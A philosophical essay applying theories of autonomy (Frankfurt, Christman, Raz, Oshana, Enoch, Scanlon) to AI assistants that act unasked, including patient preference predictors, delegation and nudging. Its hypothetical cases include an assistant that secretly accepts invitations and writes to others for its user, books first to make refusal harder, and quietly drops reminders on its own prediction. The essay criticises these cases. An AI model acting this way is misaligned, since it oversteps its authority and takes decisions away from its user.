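Christman had already proposed a test of this kind in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). By this test, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed when she paid attention to that process, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. A desire implanted by brainwashing might pass if the brainwashing also removed the urge to resist. Christman therefore also required that nothing had blocked the person's ability to reflect, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

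Ana's fondness for her friend easily passes Christman's test, since it grew over years of shared meals. Her wish to keep the booking is newer, and she has it partly because the assistant presented her with a finished arrangement. Some people would be annoyed to learn that the assistant books first because people then seldom back out, and others would be grateful, so the test can give different answers for different users in the same situation. It can also count the wish as Ana's when she has never thought about where it came from, provided she wouldn't have minded.

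The test is hard to rely on because the person who applies it is a product of the history she is judging. A citizen of *Brave New World* who learnt about her conditioning would probably not mind it. Christman's conditions on reflection should keep her from counting as autonomous, but he then needs to explain which influences distort a person's reflection and which merely shape it, as any education does. One possible answer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an influence undermines autonomy if it makes someone insufficiently sensitive to the reasons she has. By that standard, a habit of tapping "approve" is a distortion. If Ana would have approved the letter to her friend whether it accepted or declined, her approval was not a response to any reason for going.

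People can also hate how they acquired a value and still hold it. For example, one of Ana's fellow singers might resent her domineering father for forcing her through years of lessons, but now love to sing. Christman's original test implies that this love isn't her own. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he revised the test to ask whether reflecting on the history would alienate her from the value itself. It wouldn't, so the love of singing is hers.

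### Options and independence

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, argued that autonomy depends on a person's circumstances as well as her mind. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he described an autonomous person as part author of her own life, which she shapes through decisions over the years. This requires adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

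Raz used two examples to explain what he meant by an adequate range of options. A man trapped in a pit with enough food can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat and when to sleep. A woman who shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her must devote every decision to staying alive, so all her choices are momentous. Raz thought neither was autonomous, however clear they might be about their values.

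Judged this way, one booked dinner does Ana little harm. Her mind works as before, and she can still cancel. Raz required only that enough good options of different kinds stay open, not all of them. Even an assistant that handled all her small decisions might not narrow her range of options, as long as she could reverse any decision it made. It is harder to see how she would remain an author of her own life. If the assistant filled most of her evenings for years and she let each booking stand, her social life would consist of plans she hadn't chosen, even though she could have refused them.

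The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that the independence condition has no fixed meaning until we know which kind of independence self-government requires. Ana's case illustrates this, since her friend influences her too, simply by inviting her. Raz answers that coercion and manipulation both subject one person's will to another's, coercion by taking away options and manipulation by perverting the way someone chooses among the options they still have. The friend's invitation does neither. An assistant that books a table only because it expects Ana to want one probably doesn't either, but one that books first to make refusing harder might well be manipulating her, depending on how one defines manipulation.

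### Autonomy among other people

Some feminist philosophers distrusted autonomy because it seemed to glorify a person who needs nobody. Relational accounts respond that relationships and social conditions help make autonomy possible or prevent it. Technology can be one of these conditions. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, cites Joel Anderson's term "scaffolding" for the supports, including buildings and technology, that enable people to live autonomously. A reminder for the choir member who loses track of time would be scaffolding.

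In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) apply a relational view to assistants that predict what people want. They argue that preferences arise from a person's dealings with other people and the world, rather than being fixed features of her. An assistant that answers Ana's friends therefore helps to make the circumstances in which her preferences develop. A human secretary would do this too, but a secretary has a position and a life of her own, whereas the assistant exists only in relation to Ana's. They offer this view as a way of asking questions and don't claim to have shown that assistants change anyone.

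Marina Oshana draws a stricter conclusion in *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006). She argues that being autonomous means actually having authority over one's own affairs, and that no state of mind can substitute for it. On this view, a woman who freely chooses a life of complete obedience gives up her autonomy, even if she remains content. Ana keeps authority over her evenings if she can easily cancel the dinner, change what the assistant may do, or switch it off. She loses that authority if in practice she can't get free of the assistant's arrangements, even if she likes them.

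Critics reply that Oshana builds a preferred way of life into her definition. If someone can choose obedience freely and rationally and still not count as autonomous, the word seems to apply only to lives the theorist approves of. Freyenhagen (2015) explains that this alarms liberals because they fear a government acting on such an ideal would try to "force people to be free". In defence of theories like Oshana's, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument that a wholly neutral account can't explain why people value autonomy so much. A theory may then include some values, if reasonable people with different outlooks could accept them. This argument supports a milder theory better than it supports Oshana's, since many reasonable people admire monks and soldiers who live under orders.

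Catriona Mackenzie's *Three Dimensions of Autonomy* (2014) makes room for several of these concerns at once:

- Self-determination is having the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out choices that matter to one's life.
- Self-governance is having the skills to choose in line with one's own values.
- Self-authorisation is regarding oneself as entitled to decide and to answer for one's decisions. It takes some self-respect and self-trust, and recognition from other people.

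A person can have more of one kind of autonomy and less of another. The booked dinner slightly reduces Ana's self-determination, because something else made the choice and carried it out, but it doesn't affect her self-governance. Her self-authorisation could suffer if she gradually stopped thinking of her evenings as hers to plan. Mackenzie's scheme doesn't produce a total, so it can't settle whether Ana is more autonomous overall if an assistant helps her do more but makes her doubt her own judgement. But a total would hide whether someone lacks opportunities or confidence, and those problems need different kinds of help.

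In *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2003), Andrea Westlund considers a situation close to life with an assistant. She asks whether someone who habitually defers to another person can be autonomous. Her example, from the philosopher Thomas Hill, is a wife who happily wears what her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to another city for his job. Westlund argues that the wife's autonomy depends on whether she is ready to answer for the way she lives, not on whether she defers or is happy. If a friend asks about it, an autonomous wife takes the question as addressed to her and tries to give reasons, which may be religious or unfashionable and need not convince anyone. A wife who isn't autonomous can only report what her husband thinks, or can't see that there is anything for her to answer.

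Ana's friend might ask over dinner why she isn't at choir. If Ana replies that the two of them hadn't met for months and the choir could spare her, she has taken on the decision as her own, even though the assistant made it first. If she says only that the dinner was in her calendar, and finds the question odd, she is deferring in the way that worries Westlund. Ana can even let the assistant run her whole diary and still be autonomous, if she is prepared to explain why and to think again if her reasons turn out to be bad.

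In *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009), Westlund says this test requires only a disposition to answer challenges, which people can have without being eloquent. A shy person with firm values may therefore pass even if she freezes when someone challenges her. Westlund also says a challenge has to suit the relationship and the situation before it calls for an answer, so people don't have to answer bullies. These conditions make the test fairer to people who are bad at explaining themselves, but they also make it harder for an outsider to tell who passes.

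### What psychologists measure

Many psychologists who study autonomy rely on self-determination theory, which Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. Ryan and Deci hold that everyone has psychological needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others, and that people do badly when these needs go unmet. By autonomy they mean acting willingly and approving of what one is doing, as opposed to feeling pressured or controlled. They don't equate it with independence, since people can willingly rely on others.

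Ryan and Deci arrange motives by how far a person has made them her own. Ana might go to dinner only because her friend would be angry if she didn't, which they call external regulation. If she goes to avoid feeling guilty, the pressure comes from inside her, and they call this introjected regulation. Her motive is more autonomous if she goes because she values the friendship, and still more autonomous if valuing it fits with everything else she cares about. If she goes because she enjoys her friend's company, her motivation is intrinsic. This account has much in common with what Frankfurt and Dworkin wrote about endorsement, and Ryan and Deci draw on both.

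Researchers usually measure autonomy by asking people how much they agree with statements about feeling free to choose, doing what really interests them, or doing things because they have to. The answers measure felt autonomy, a person's sense of being in charge of a choice. Felt autonomy is often good evidence of actual autonomy, because people tend to notice threats, nagging and guilt. But people can't report an influence they haven't noticed. For example, on the morning after her brainwashing, Beth would report that she works because she loves it.

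Felt autonomy still matters, because Ryan, Deci and others have found that people who report more of it also tend to report greater well-being and to persist longer at what they do. An assistant that made its users feel pushed around would therefore harm them even if their choices remained their own. Researchers can also reduce their reliance on self-reports by having observers rate how controlling a teacher or a doctor is. But a study that uses only questionnaires could find that an assistant leaves felt autonomy unchanged without showing that its users still govern their own choices.

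### Three versions of the dinner

In the first version, the assistant tells Ana about the booking after making it. In a second, it shows her the invitation and asks what she wants to do. In a third, it accepts, books the table and writes to the choir without telling her. The dinner appears in her calendar, and she assumes she agreed to it when she was busy. In all three versions, she goes and has a good time.

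| Account | The assistant asks Ana | It tells her afterwards | She never notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: higher-order desires | Her choice, if she goes from a desire she wants to act on | Her choice, if she would have cancelled had she wanted to | Her will may be as free as before |
| Watson: values | Her choice, if she judges dinner the better thing to do | Her choice, unless she goes only to avoid awkwardness | Her choice if dinner fits her values, though she never compared it with choir |
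| Christman and Mele: history | Her choice, unless she would object to how the question influenced her | Her choice, if she accepts how she came to want it | Depends on whether she would object if she found out |
| Raz: options and independence | Her choice, if nobody has manipulated her | Little loss from one booking, more from years of them | She could have refused, but didn't know there was anything to refuse |
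| Oshana: actual authority | She has authority | She keeps it if she can easily cancel and stop the assistant | She had no effective authority over the evening |
| Mackenzie: three dimensions | No loss in any dimension | Some loss of self-determination | A greater loss of self-determination, and no chance to authorise the decision |
| Westlund: answerability | Her choice, if she is ready to answer for it | Her choice, if she takes it on as hers to answer for | She would be answering for a decision she wrongly thinks she made |
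| Ryan and Deci: felt autonomy | High, unless she feels pressed | Lower if she feels cornered | High, because she feels that she chose |

None of these accounts requires Ana to find the restaurant or write the letters herself, and most don't require her to deliberate about each invitation. So unrequested help does not in itself violate autonomy. The accounts also broadly imply that the choice remains hers if the assistant asks a fair question and she gives her answer some thought. If she approves by reflex, the choice may not be hers, because her approval needn't reflect her values or any reason for going.

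People who disagree about what autonomy is also widely agree that Ana should be able to cancel the dinner easily, for reasons beyond the harm of a wrong guess. If cancelling is hard, she may attend the dinner against her own will or judgement, as Frankfurt and Watson feared. She also has fewer real options and less authority over her evening, and is more likely to feel pressured.

The accounts disagree most about the dinner Ana never questions. Frankfurt wrote that someone who has unknowingly lost the freedom to do what she wants may still have a will as free as before. Oshana would count the loss whether or not Ana knew about it. The two are partly talking about different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* distinguish governing oneself from exercising control over one's life. Ana could act only on her own values all evening and still have had no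 control over where she spent it. Someone who cares only about self-government would set *v*, what she loses by having the decision made for her, close to zero for a dinner she endorses, while someone who also cares about control would set it higher.

Even Frankfurt's account gives the assistant no reason to keep the booking secret. Ana has to know about the booking before she can ask herself whether she wanted to go, cancel if she didn't, tell the assistant never to do it again, or explain herself to the choir.

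## If the assistant predicts the choice correctly, is anything lost?

Suppose the assistant that books first and reports afterwards was right about Ana, and she would have chosen the dinner anyway. Someone might argue that she has lost nothing:

1. Ana would have chosen the dinner if the assistant had asked her.
2. Because the assistant arranged the dinner, she gets the same evening she would have chosen.
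3. Making a choice is valuable only because it tends to get people what they want.
4. So Ana loses nothing by not making this choice, and she saves the trouble of deciding.

If the argument works, the loss to Ana from having the decision made for her, *v*, is zero whenever the assistant guesses right. Anyone who thinks she loses something even then must reject at least one of the first three steps.

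### Would she have chosen it?

The first step depends on when we imagine Ana choosing. Her answer may change within the hour, so there may be no single fact about what she would have chosen.

The answer Ana would have given can also conflict with her commitments. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes an unconscious patient whose deep commitment to Christian Science requires him to refuse a blood transfusion. If he were awake and facing death, however, he would give in and ask for the blood. Predicting his answer therefore favours the transfusion, even though his commitments count against it. Enoch isn't sure what to say about this patient. Ana's case would be similar if she had resolved in January to stop missing rehearsals but would have given way as soon as her friend asked. An assistant could predict her answer correctly and still help her break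 her resolution.

No one can check the prediction afterwards either, because Ana never makes the choice that would have confirmed it. Her going to the dinner proves little, since she may go only because cancelling is awkward. At best, the assistant can point to similar cases in which it guessed her answer correctly before asking her. Those cases are good evidence, but they show only that the first step is probably true.

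### What choosing is good for

Even if the first step is true, the third is doubtful. In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes three kinds of value that a choice can have for the person who makes it. One is instrumental, meaning that choosing helps the person get what they will enjoy. Scanlon likes to order his own food in a restaurant because his response to the menu is usually a good guide to what he will enjoy. It is a worse guide if he is drunk, doesn't know the cuisine or wants to show off his French, and then he might eat better if a friend ordered for him. So the instrumental value of choosing for oneself depends on how else the choice could be made. If an assistant could predict what Ana would enjoy better than she could, she would have no instrumental reason to choose.

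Choosing can also have demonstrative value, because it shows something about the person who chooses. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would be more likely to like one she picked herself, because his choice shows how he feels about her and how much thought he has given to the occasion. If Ana gives up choir for a friend who has had a bad month, the friend learns that she matters to Ana, but if the assistant accepts for Ana, the friend learns only that software predicted Ana would come. The second step of the argument is doubtful too, because the two evenings differ in a way that both women may care about.

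The third kind of value is symbolic. When people expect competent adults to make a choice themselves, not getting to make it can suggest that a person isn't competent. Scanlon might order his own meal, even if he eats less well, to avoid admitting in public how little he knows about food. Ana may lose little of this value if her assistant treats all its users alike, but she would lose more if her brother had set it up because he thought she couldn't manage her own diary.

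People may value being offered a choice even if they don't want to make it. *The concise argument*, an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, highlights how Tom Walker uses Scanlon's idea of symbolic value to explain why choice matters in healthcare. A patient may not want to choose between two similar antibiotics but still want the doctor to offer the choice. Likewise, Ana might want the assistant to ask about Thursday so that she can tell it to decide.

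Having to choose can also have negative value. Scanlon would rather not be the one who decides whether his friend or a stranger gets a job. Ana might be relieved not to have to choose between her friend and the choir, but few choir directors would accept the excuse that her phone made the choice.

John Stuart Mill gave a further reason for making one's own choices in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people exercise perception, judgement and moral preference only when they make choices, and that these faculties, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life, he wrote, needs no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation". Mill granted that such a person might be guided onto a good path and kept out of harm's way, but he thought it mattered what sort of people we are as well as what we do. He thought it would be a considerable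 loss to exchange people for machines in human form, even if the machines could build houses, try court cases and say prayers.

Mill was worried about people who let custom settle their whole way of life, and one dinner will not dull Ana's judgement. Experiments would have to show whether people do lose the ability to decide. But Mill also thought that using one's own judgement is part of living well, so on his view a life of correct predictions would lack something even if the person's abilities stayed intact. Someone who is content with pleasant evenings they didn't choose may disagree.

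People also disagree about the value of particular choices. Scanlon gives the example of the buzzer that reminds drivers to fasten their seat belts, which some people resent as an intrusion but he considers trivial. He distinguishes the value of a choice to one person, which depends on her values and how well she chooses, from the rough standard value that people use when they argue about rules. They assume, for example, that choosing whom to live with matters a great deal. A company that sets defaults for millions of users has to start from standard values like these. By that measure, Ana's choice of how to spend an evening with a friend deserves more protection than her choice of how to sort her mail, even though some users would feel the reverse.

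### Consent she would have given

A defender of the assistant might accept all this but reply that Ana would at least have consented. People often appeal to such hypothetical consent. For example, doctors may think they can give an unconscious patient the blood she needs because she would have agreed if she were awake.

Enoch discusses two objections. The first is that hypothetical consent isn't consent. Consent is a power that has an effect only when someone uses it. Telling a thirsty man that there would have been water in other circumstances doesn't relieve his thirst. The second is that hypothetical consent adds no justification. The patient would have agreed because she wants to live, and that already seems a good enough reason to treat her.

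Enoch answers both by asking why consent matters. One reason is non-alienation, the concern that people should be able to live by their own deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, the concern that they should have the last say over certain matters. To illustrate sovereignty, Enoch describes his daughter refusing to pass him the salt at dinner, even after he insists, because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments involve salt, so she isn't alienating him from anything. But she is ignoring that he should decide how salty his dinner is.

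Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation. In reply to the second objection, Enoch argues that doctors who withhold blood from an unconscious Christian Scientist need not believe in her religion, and would have the same reason to withhold it from a Jehovah's Witness. Both patients are deeply committed to refusing blood, and their hypothetical refusal reflects that commitment. But hypothetical consent can't serve sovereignty, because the person never actually made the decision. Enoch remarks that a dictatorship that governs in line with everyone's deep commitments but gives them no say is "still very much a dictatorship".

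By this reasoning, a correct prediction can spare Ana an evening that conflicts with her values, but it can't give her the last say. Her case differs from Enoch's because he had asked for the salt and she hadn't said anything. The two cases would be closer if his daughter had salted his soup exactly as he likes it before he sat down. Many fathers would be pleased. But if he told her he would rather do it himself and she kept salting it, she would be overriding him, however good the soup was. If an assistant books one dinner correctly, that is less serious than overruling Ana, though it takes away her chance to speak first.

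Ana's willingness to say yes also doesn't show that she is willing to let the assistant answer without asking her. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. An assistant that predicts with 95% confidence that Ana would accept the dinner may be unable to predict whether she would resent not being asked.

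Suppose the assistant could predict that too, and knew Ana wouldn't mind. Whether she would still lose anything depends on why sovereignty matters. It may matter in itself, or only because people who have the last say usually end up living by their own commitments. Enoch leaves this open. If sovereignty matters only because of how people end up living, Ana would have little reason to want the last say once the assistant was reliable enough. In a later article, Enoch writes that an autonomous life is better precisely because it is autonomous, and is more autonomous the more control the person has over it. That suggests control is worth something even when it doesn't change the result.

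### Patients nobody can ask

Doctors and philosophers have argued for years about whether a correct prediction can stand in for a choice, because some patients can't choose. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after her heart stopped. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. In such cases relatives are usually supposed to make a "substituted judgement", meaning they choose as the patient would have chosen.

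In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an algorithm, the patient preference predictor, to help decide treatment for patients who can't communicate. It would use a large survey of which treatments people would want in various situations, along with details such as their age, gender and insurance status, to estimate what people like the patient tend to want. Relatives and doctors could take the estimate into account, and in some versions it might replace part of the relatives' role.

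The proposal is attractive partly because relatives often guess wrong. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of people, in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical emergencies and their relatives or other surrogates tried to predict the answers. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of similar research, gives a median agreement of 71% between patients and surrogates. Earp and colleagues are more pessimistic, saying that relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best.

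Critics such as Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin object that accuracy isn't enough. Even if most young women would refuse tube feeding, this patient probably wouldn't have considered other women's choices in making up her mind. In the strongest version of the objection, a decision made for her should rest only on reasons, values and evidence that she did take into account or would have. Jakob Mainz adds that patients may care how others reach the decision as well as what the decision is. A woman might want her husband to choose for her even if she knew a computer would be right more often.

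Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, respond by proposing a personalised predictor. They would train a language model on the patient's emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires from when she was well. It would estimate which treatment she would want, how strongly, and how much she would want her family involved. It might predict that this patient, unlike most women her age, would want the feeding to continue.

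Some critics doubt that such a model could grasp the patient's reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that this depends on what "understanding" means, and that people don't reach all their preferences by reasoning. This only partly answers the critics, because a model could predict that a woman would refuse treatment just because people who write emails like hers often do. The prediction would use her own data but still rest on a correlation. But a husband who says "she hated hospitals" is also inferring from what he has seen. It seems unfair to demand that software reproduce her reasoning when nobody expects this of him.

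There is little evidence so far that a predictor would do better than a patient's relative. Earp and colleagues report that an early prototype built by other researchers was correct up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as relatives are. Predictors are hard to test on real cases because the patient may die, or may recover and no longer want what she wanted before. Researchers therefore test them on healthy people's answers about imaginary illnesses.

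People who have made these decisions for others seem open to predictors but unwilling to give up control. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, and 21 supported using a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests instead of trying to guess what she would choose. A major theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made.

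### What carries over to people who can decide

The case for a predictor in medicine depends on nobody being able to ask the patient. The alternative is a relative's guess, so a predictor might be useful even if it is wrong nearly a third of the time. Ana's assistant can do much better by asking her. The accuracy that would justify consulting a machine about an unconscious patient is far from enough to justify bypassing someone who is awake. Enoch similarly thinks sovereignty matters when a patient is awake but is no longer relevant in the same way when she is unconscious. Ana is a little more like the unconscious patient when she is on a plane and her friend needs an answer, but she will land in a few hours and can object then.

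The critics' objections also apply to Ana. Her assistant might book the dinner because people with her messaging habits nearly always accept, whereas she would have gone because her friend had been ill. If the choir director asks why she was absent, the assistant's reason won't help her, and she will have to think of her own. Ana can also tell the assistant how she wants decisions made, so it doesn't need to infer this from her emails.

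Earp and colleagues report a proposal by Ballantyne and Style that suits someone like Ana particularly well. The medical predictor could fill in an advance directive, a document recording the treatments a person would want, while she can still approve or edit it. The prediction then saves her work without replacing her decision. This is the "prepares and asks" level of initiative, and its usual weakness is that she may sign without reading.

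### Handing the decision over

Defenders of AI assistants can also point out that people already let others decide for them. Executives let secretaries book their travel, couples leave holiday planning to whichever of them enjoys it, and patients tell doctors to do whatever they think best. Few people would say that an executive has lost control of her life because her secretary chose her flight.

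Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) that people can have good reasons to want fewer choices. Comparing options takes time and information. Options also make people responsible for things that used to be nobody's fault. For example, once a prenatal test can detect a condition, others may blame parents for not taking it. Ana's invitation is a minor example, because once the assistant asks her about Thursday, she has to disappoint someone. Scanlon credits Dworkin with showing how much the value of choice varies, and adds that people also differ in how much they value having a choice about whether to choose. So a woman who decides to let an assistant manage her evenings may be exercising her autonomy by doing so.

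But Ana made no such decision in the story. Her assistant pre-empted her, which differs from delegation in three ways.

First, to delegate a decision, Ana has to know that she is handing it over and roughly what the assistant will do with it. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon imagines someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on a screen of small print to get rid of it. If Ana enabled "smart replies" in this way, she gave the company a record of consent without really deciding anything. She also needs to find out later what the assistant has done.

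Delegation also has limits, even when nobody has stated them. A secretary who manages Ana's diary may move a dentist's appointment but may not resign from the choir on her behalf. Such limits leave room for interpretation. Enoch gives the example of a composer who seems to have made a mistake in a score. Correcting it may respect her sovereignty, but not if she insists that it isn't a mistake. Similarly, an assistant can fill small gaps in Ana's instructions, but it can't take on wider authority just because it predicts she would grant it.

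The third difference is the power to revoke. Ana has to be able to easily cancel a particular booking and withdraw the authority altogether. There are exceptions, because people sometimes want to bind themselves. Dworkin's example was Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas when he heard the Sirens. A gambler might want an assistant that blocks betting sites and refuses to unblock them for a month. He still chooses to give up his power to revoke, and he knows for how long.

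These conditions matter even when the prediction and the outcome are the same. Suppose Ana had told the assistant, "Accept dinners with old friends, even if I miss a rehearsal, but never two weeks running." If it then booked Thursday's dinner, she would have had the final say over the rule it followed, whereas if it booked the dinner based only on a prediction, she would have had no say until afterwards.

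Marriage seems to be a counterexample, since spouses accept invitations for each other without written permission. But they have learned each other's limits through years of complaints and apologies, and a husband who accepts a dinner invitation for his wife usually has to attend too. Ana's silence about her assistant's bookings is weaker evidence of permission than a spouse's silence, because she may never have looked at them.

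Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, ask for something similar but stricter. They consider four requirements from research on controlling AI systems: the assistant should keep within explicit moral limits, it and its user should understand the situation in compatible ways, the user should have the ability and authority to intervene, and every action should be traceable to a person who knows they are responsible for it. They doubt that the first requirement can be met easily, because nobody has settled what duties an all-purpose assistant has or who should define them. A human assistant who misjudges her duties creates extra work for her employer, who has to check everything. If Ana had to supervise her assistant that closely, she would gain nothing by delegating.

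Whether to delegate also depends on the task. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2018 that people should ask where a task's value lies before giving it to an AI assistant. When friends split a restaurant bill, only the right total matters, so they lose nothing by leaving it to software. An affectionate message may matter because the sender stopped to think about someone. Danaher thought that scheduling such messages at the start of the week need not be insincere if the sender means them, but he accepted that some moments call for a person's immediate attention. By this test, Ana can let the assistant find a table. The apology to the choir is harder to delegate, since the other singers may want to know that she thought about letting them down.

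Danaher didn't think assistants posed a special threat to autonomy. He pointed out that religions and governments have always shaped people's options, that an assistant can help people who have too many options, and that much of what people do is unthinking habit anyway. But assistants in 2018 mostly made recommendations, and his argument relied partly on people being able to veto them. An assistant that acts and then reports lets the user object only after it has acted. The comparison with habit is also weaker than it looks, because Ana's habit of saying yes to her friends grew out of many evenings when she did choose, and no company can change it overnight with an update.

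### When initiative adds to autonomy

For some people, an assistant that waits for instructions threatens autonomy more than one that acts unasked. *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* (London, Razin and colleagues, 2023) considers people with mild cognitive impairment, whose memory or judgement has begun to decline. Suppose an elderly man in Ana's choir finds planning hard and wants help getting to rehearsal. He would struggle to set up the reminders himself. Relatives could do it, but some people have none nearby, and others find their help intrusive.

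An assistant that knows he loves singing could plan the reminders itself and tell him when to look for his coat. This gives him more control over his life than staying at home or relying on his daughter to telephone every Thursday. On Mackenzie's account of autonomy, it adds to his self-determination. Such reminders also require little initiative from the assistant.

An assistant that takes more initiative would also bring more risk. London and colleagues imagine one that listens to a medical appointment and writes a summary without being asked. People often communicate by hints and tone, which software may miss, and a patient who has forgotten the conversation can't tell what the summary leaves out. The patient could ask the assistant to check every point with them, but answering would be tiring and would again depend on memory. The people who gain most from initiative may therefore be the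 least able to supervise it or withdraw their permission. They may also have given up other arrangements because they trusted the assistant, so if it fails, they are worse off than if they had never used it. London and colleagues also warn that users may gradually adapt their goals to whatever the system can do.

While he can still plan well, the man could settle some of this by saying which matters the assistant may handle, whom it should tell if he seems confused, and which decisions it should always leave to him. But he may change his mind. If he says one evening that he doesn't want to hear about choir any more, the assistant can't easily tell whether he has thought it over or is having a bad day. It could mention the choir again the following week. If he understands what he is giving up and still refuses, the decision is his, as it is when Enoch asks for the salt.

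His age is not a reason to treat him differently. Scanlon thought that restricting people for their own good is easier to justify when nearly everyone is prone to the same mistake, because then the restriction doesn't mark any group as inferior. An assistant that took over more decisions when its user turned 75 would mark older people as inferior, including those whose judgement was sound.

Now suppose the assistant predicts that rehearsals have begun to exhaust him and that he would be happier at home, so it stops reminding him. Even if it is right about both, he would have left the choir without deciding to, and he might not remember enough to ask why.

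## Are unrequested suggestions nudges, and do nudges respect autonomy?

An assistant that only makes suggestions leaves the decision to Ana, but it can still influence what she decides, for instance by drafting an acceptance but not a refusal. Employers and governments have long influenced people in similar ways, for example by enrolling workers in a pension scheme unless they object. Philosophers and economists have debated whether such nudges respect autonomy, and many of their arguments apply to assistants.

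The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. In their sense, a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid and must leave people's options and incentives largely unchanged. A cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts fruit at eye level, but not when it bans junk food.

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging on three grounds. First, some influence is unavoidable. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) argues that people's preferences are often ill-formed, so default rules, wording and starting points will affect their choices whether or not anyone plans it. Second, people remain free to opt out. Third, a good nudge makes people better off by their own judgement rather than an official's.

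### Is some steering unavoidable?

Whatever Ana's assistant puts on the screen can influence her reply. If it offers her an acceptance and a refusal, it has to list one first, and if it shows her only her friend's message, she is still influenced by the cheerful wording.

The Oxford philosopher Koralus (2025) argues in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* that this proves less than Sunstein thinks. He points out that an employer can enrol workers by default, leave them out by default, or make them choose. Making them choose takes up their time, and the order of the answers might still matter a little, but a forced choice needn't favour either answer much. He adds that researchers have to work hard to find wordings that reliably change people's choices, and that some of these effects fade with practice. For example, people tend to overvalue things they already own, but experienced traders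 do so less. For many choices, then, a designer could pick from several presentations that lead to about the same result.

Koralus also objects to calling every influence choice architecture. Sunstein includes influences that nobody designed, such as a sunny day or a romantic moon. Koralus replies that we might as well call the uncharted Amazon rainforest garden architecture and conclude that gardening is inevitable. For assistants, this means that unavoidable influences don't excuse designed ones. The friend's wording would influence Ana anyway, but the company chose to show her one draft instead of two.

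Koralus does accept that people can't give every choice their full attention, so an assistant needs some defaults. But we can't infer from this which defaults it should have or who should set them.

### A reminder, a draft and a booking

Whether the other two parts of the defence cover Ana's assistant depends on what it does. *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (Saghai, 2013) offers a stricter definition that helps sort the cases. By this definition, a nudge must work mainly through quick, shallow thinking, leave the person with at least the options she had before, and let her resist it without effort.

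| What the assistant does | Is it a nudge? |
|---|---|
| Tells Ana at four o'clock that choir starts at seven | Yes in the broad sense, since Sunstein counts giving information. By Saghai's definition it is closer to giving her a reason. |
| Says that dinner would make this her third missed rehearsal | Yes, if it works by drawing her eye to one consideration out of several |
| Shows a drafted acceptance, but no drafted refusal | Yes, as long as refusing takes little effort |
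| Reserves a table she can cancel with one tap, and tells nobody | Yes. It works like a default. |
| Accepts the invitation, books the table and writes to the choir | No. It has removed one of her options. |

The last case goes beyond a nudge because the assistant took away Ana's option to decline the invitation. Now that it has accepted for her, she can only go back on the acceptance, which her friend will take differently.

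Automatic pension enrolment, the standard example of a nudge, also acts first and lets people object later. But it can differ from an assistant's action in how far leaving puts the person back where she started. A worker who leaves the scheme early and gets her contributions back has lost little more than the time it took to fill in a form. If the assistant has reserved a table but told nobody, Ana can also get back to roughly where she started, but not once it has written to her friend.

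Another difference is who sets the goal. Sunstein has given the satnav as a model nudge, because it recommends a route and the driver can take another. But the driver has already chosen the destination. A reminder about choir is similar, since Ana joined the choir and wants to sing. When the assistant suggests dinner, it is guessing what she wants as well as how to get it, so the suggestion can't be justified by a goal she has already set.

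Calling a suggestion a nudge also doesn't show that it is for Ana's benefit. Saghai separates nudging from libertarian paternalism, Thaler and Sunstein's name for nudging people for their own good. His example is a health insurer that, mainly to save money, supplies generic drugs unless patients ask for the brand. An assistant that lists a restaurant first when the restaurant pays for placement may be nudging in the same sense, but the third part of the defence doesn't apply to it.

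### Easy to refuse and hard to resist

Ana can always ignore a draft, but that may not be easy at the end of a long day. Saghai thinks a person can easily resist an influence only if she can notice the pressure, she can stop herself from going along with it, and the influence doesn't create or take advantage of circumstances that make either of these hard. The circumstances he lists include time pressure, stress, tiredness, distraction and deference to authority.

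If an influence leaves someone's options open but fails this test, Saghai calls it a "behavioural prod". One of his examples is a television advertisement in which a dull voice reads out a drug's side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist it, but not easily.

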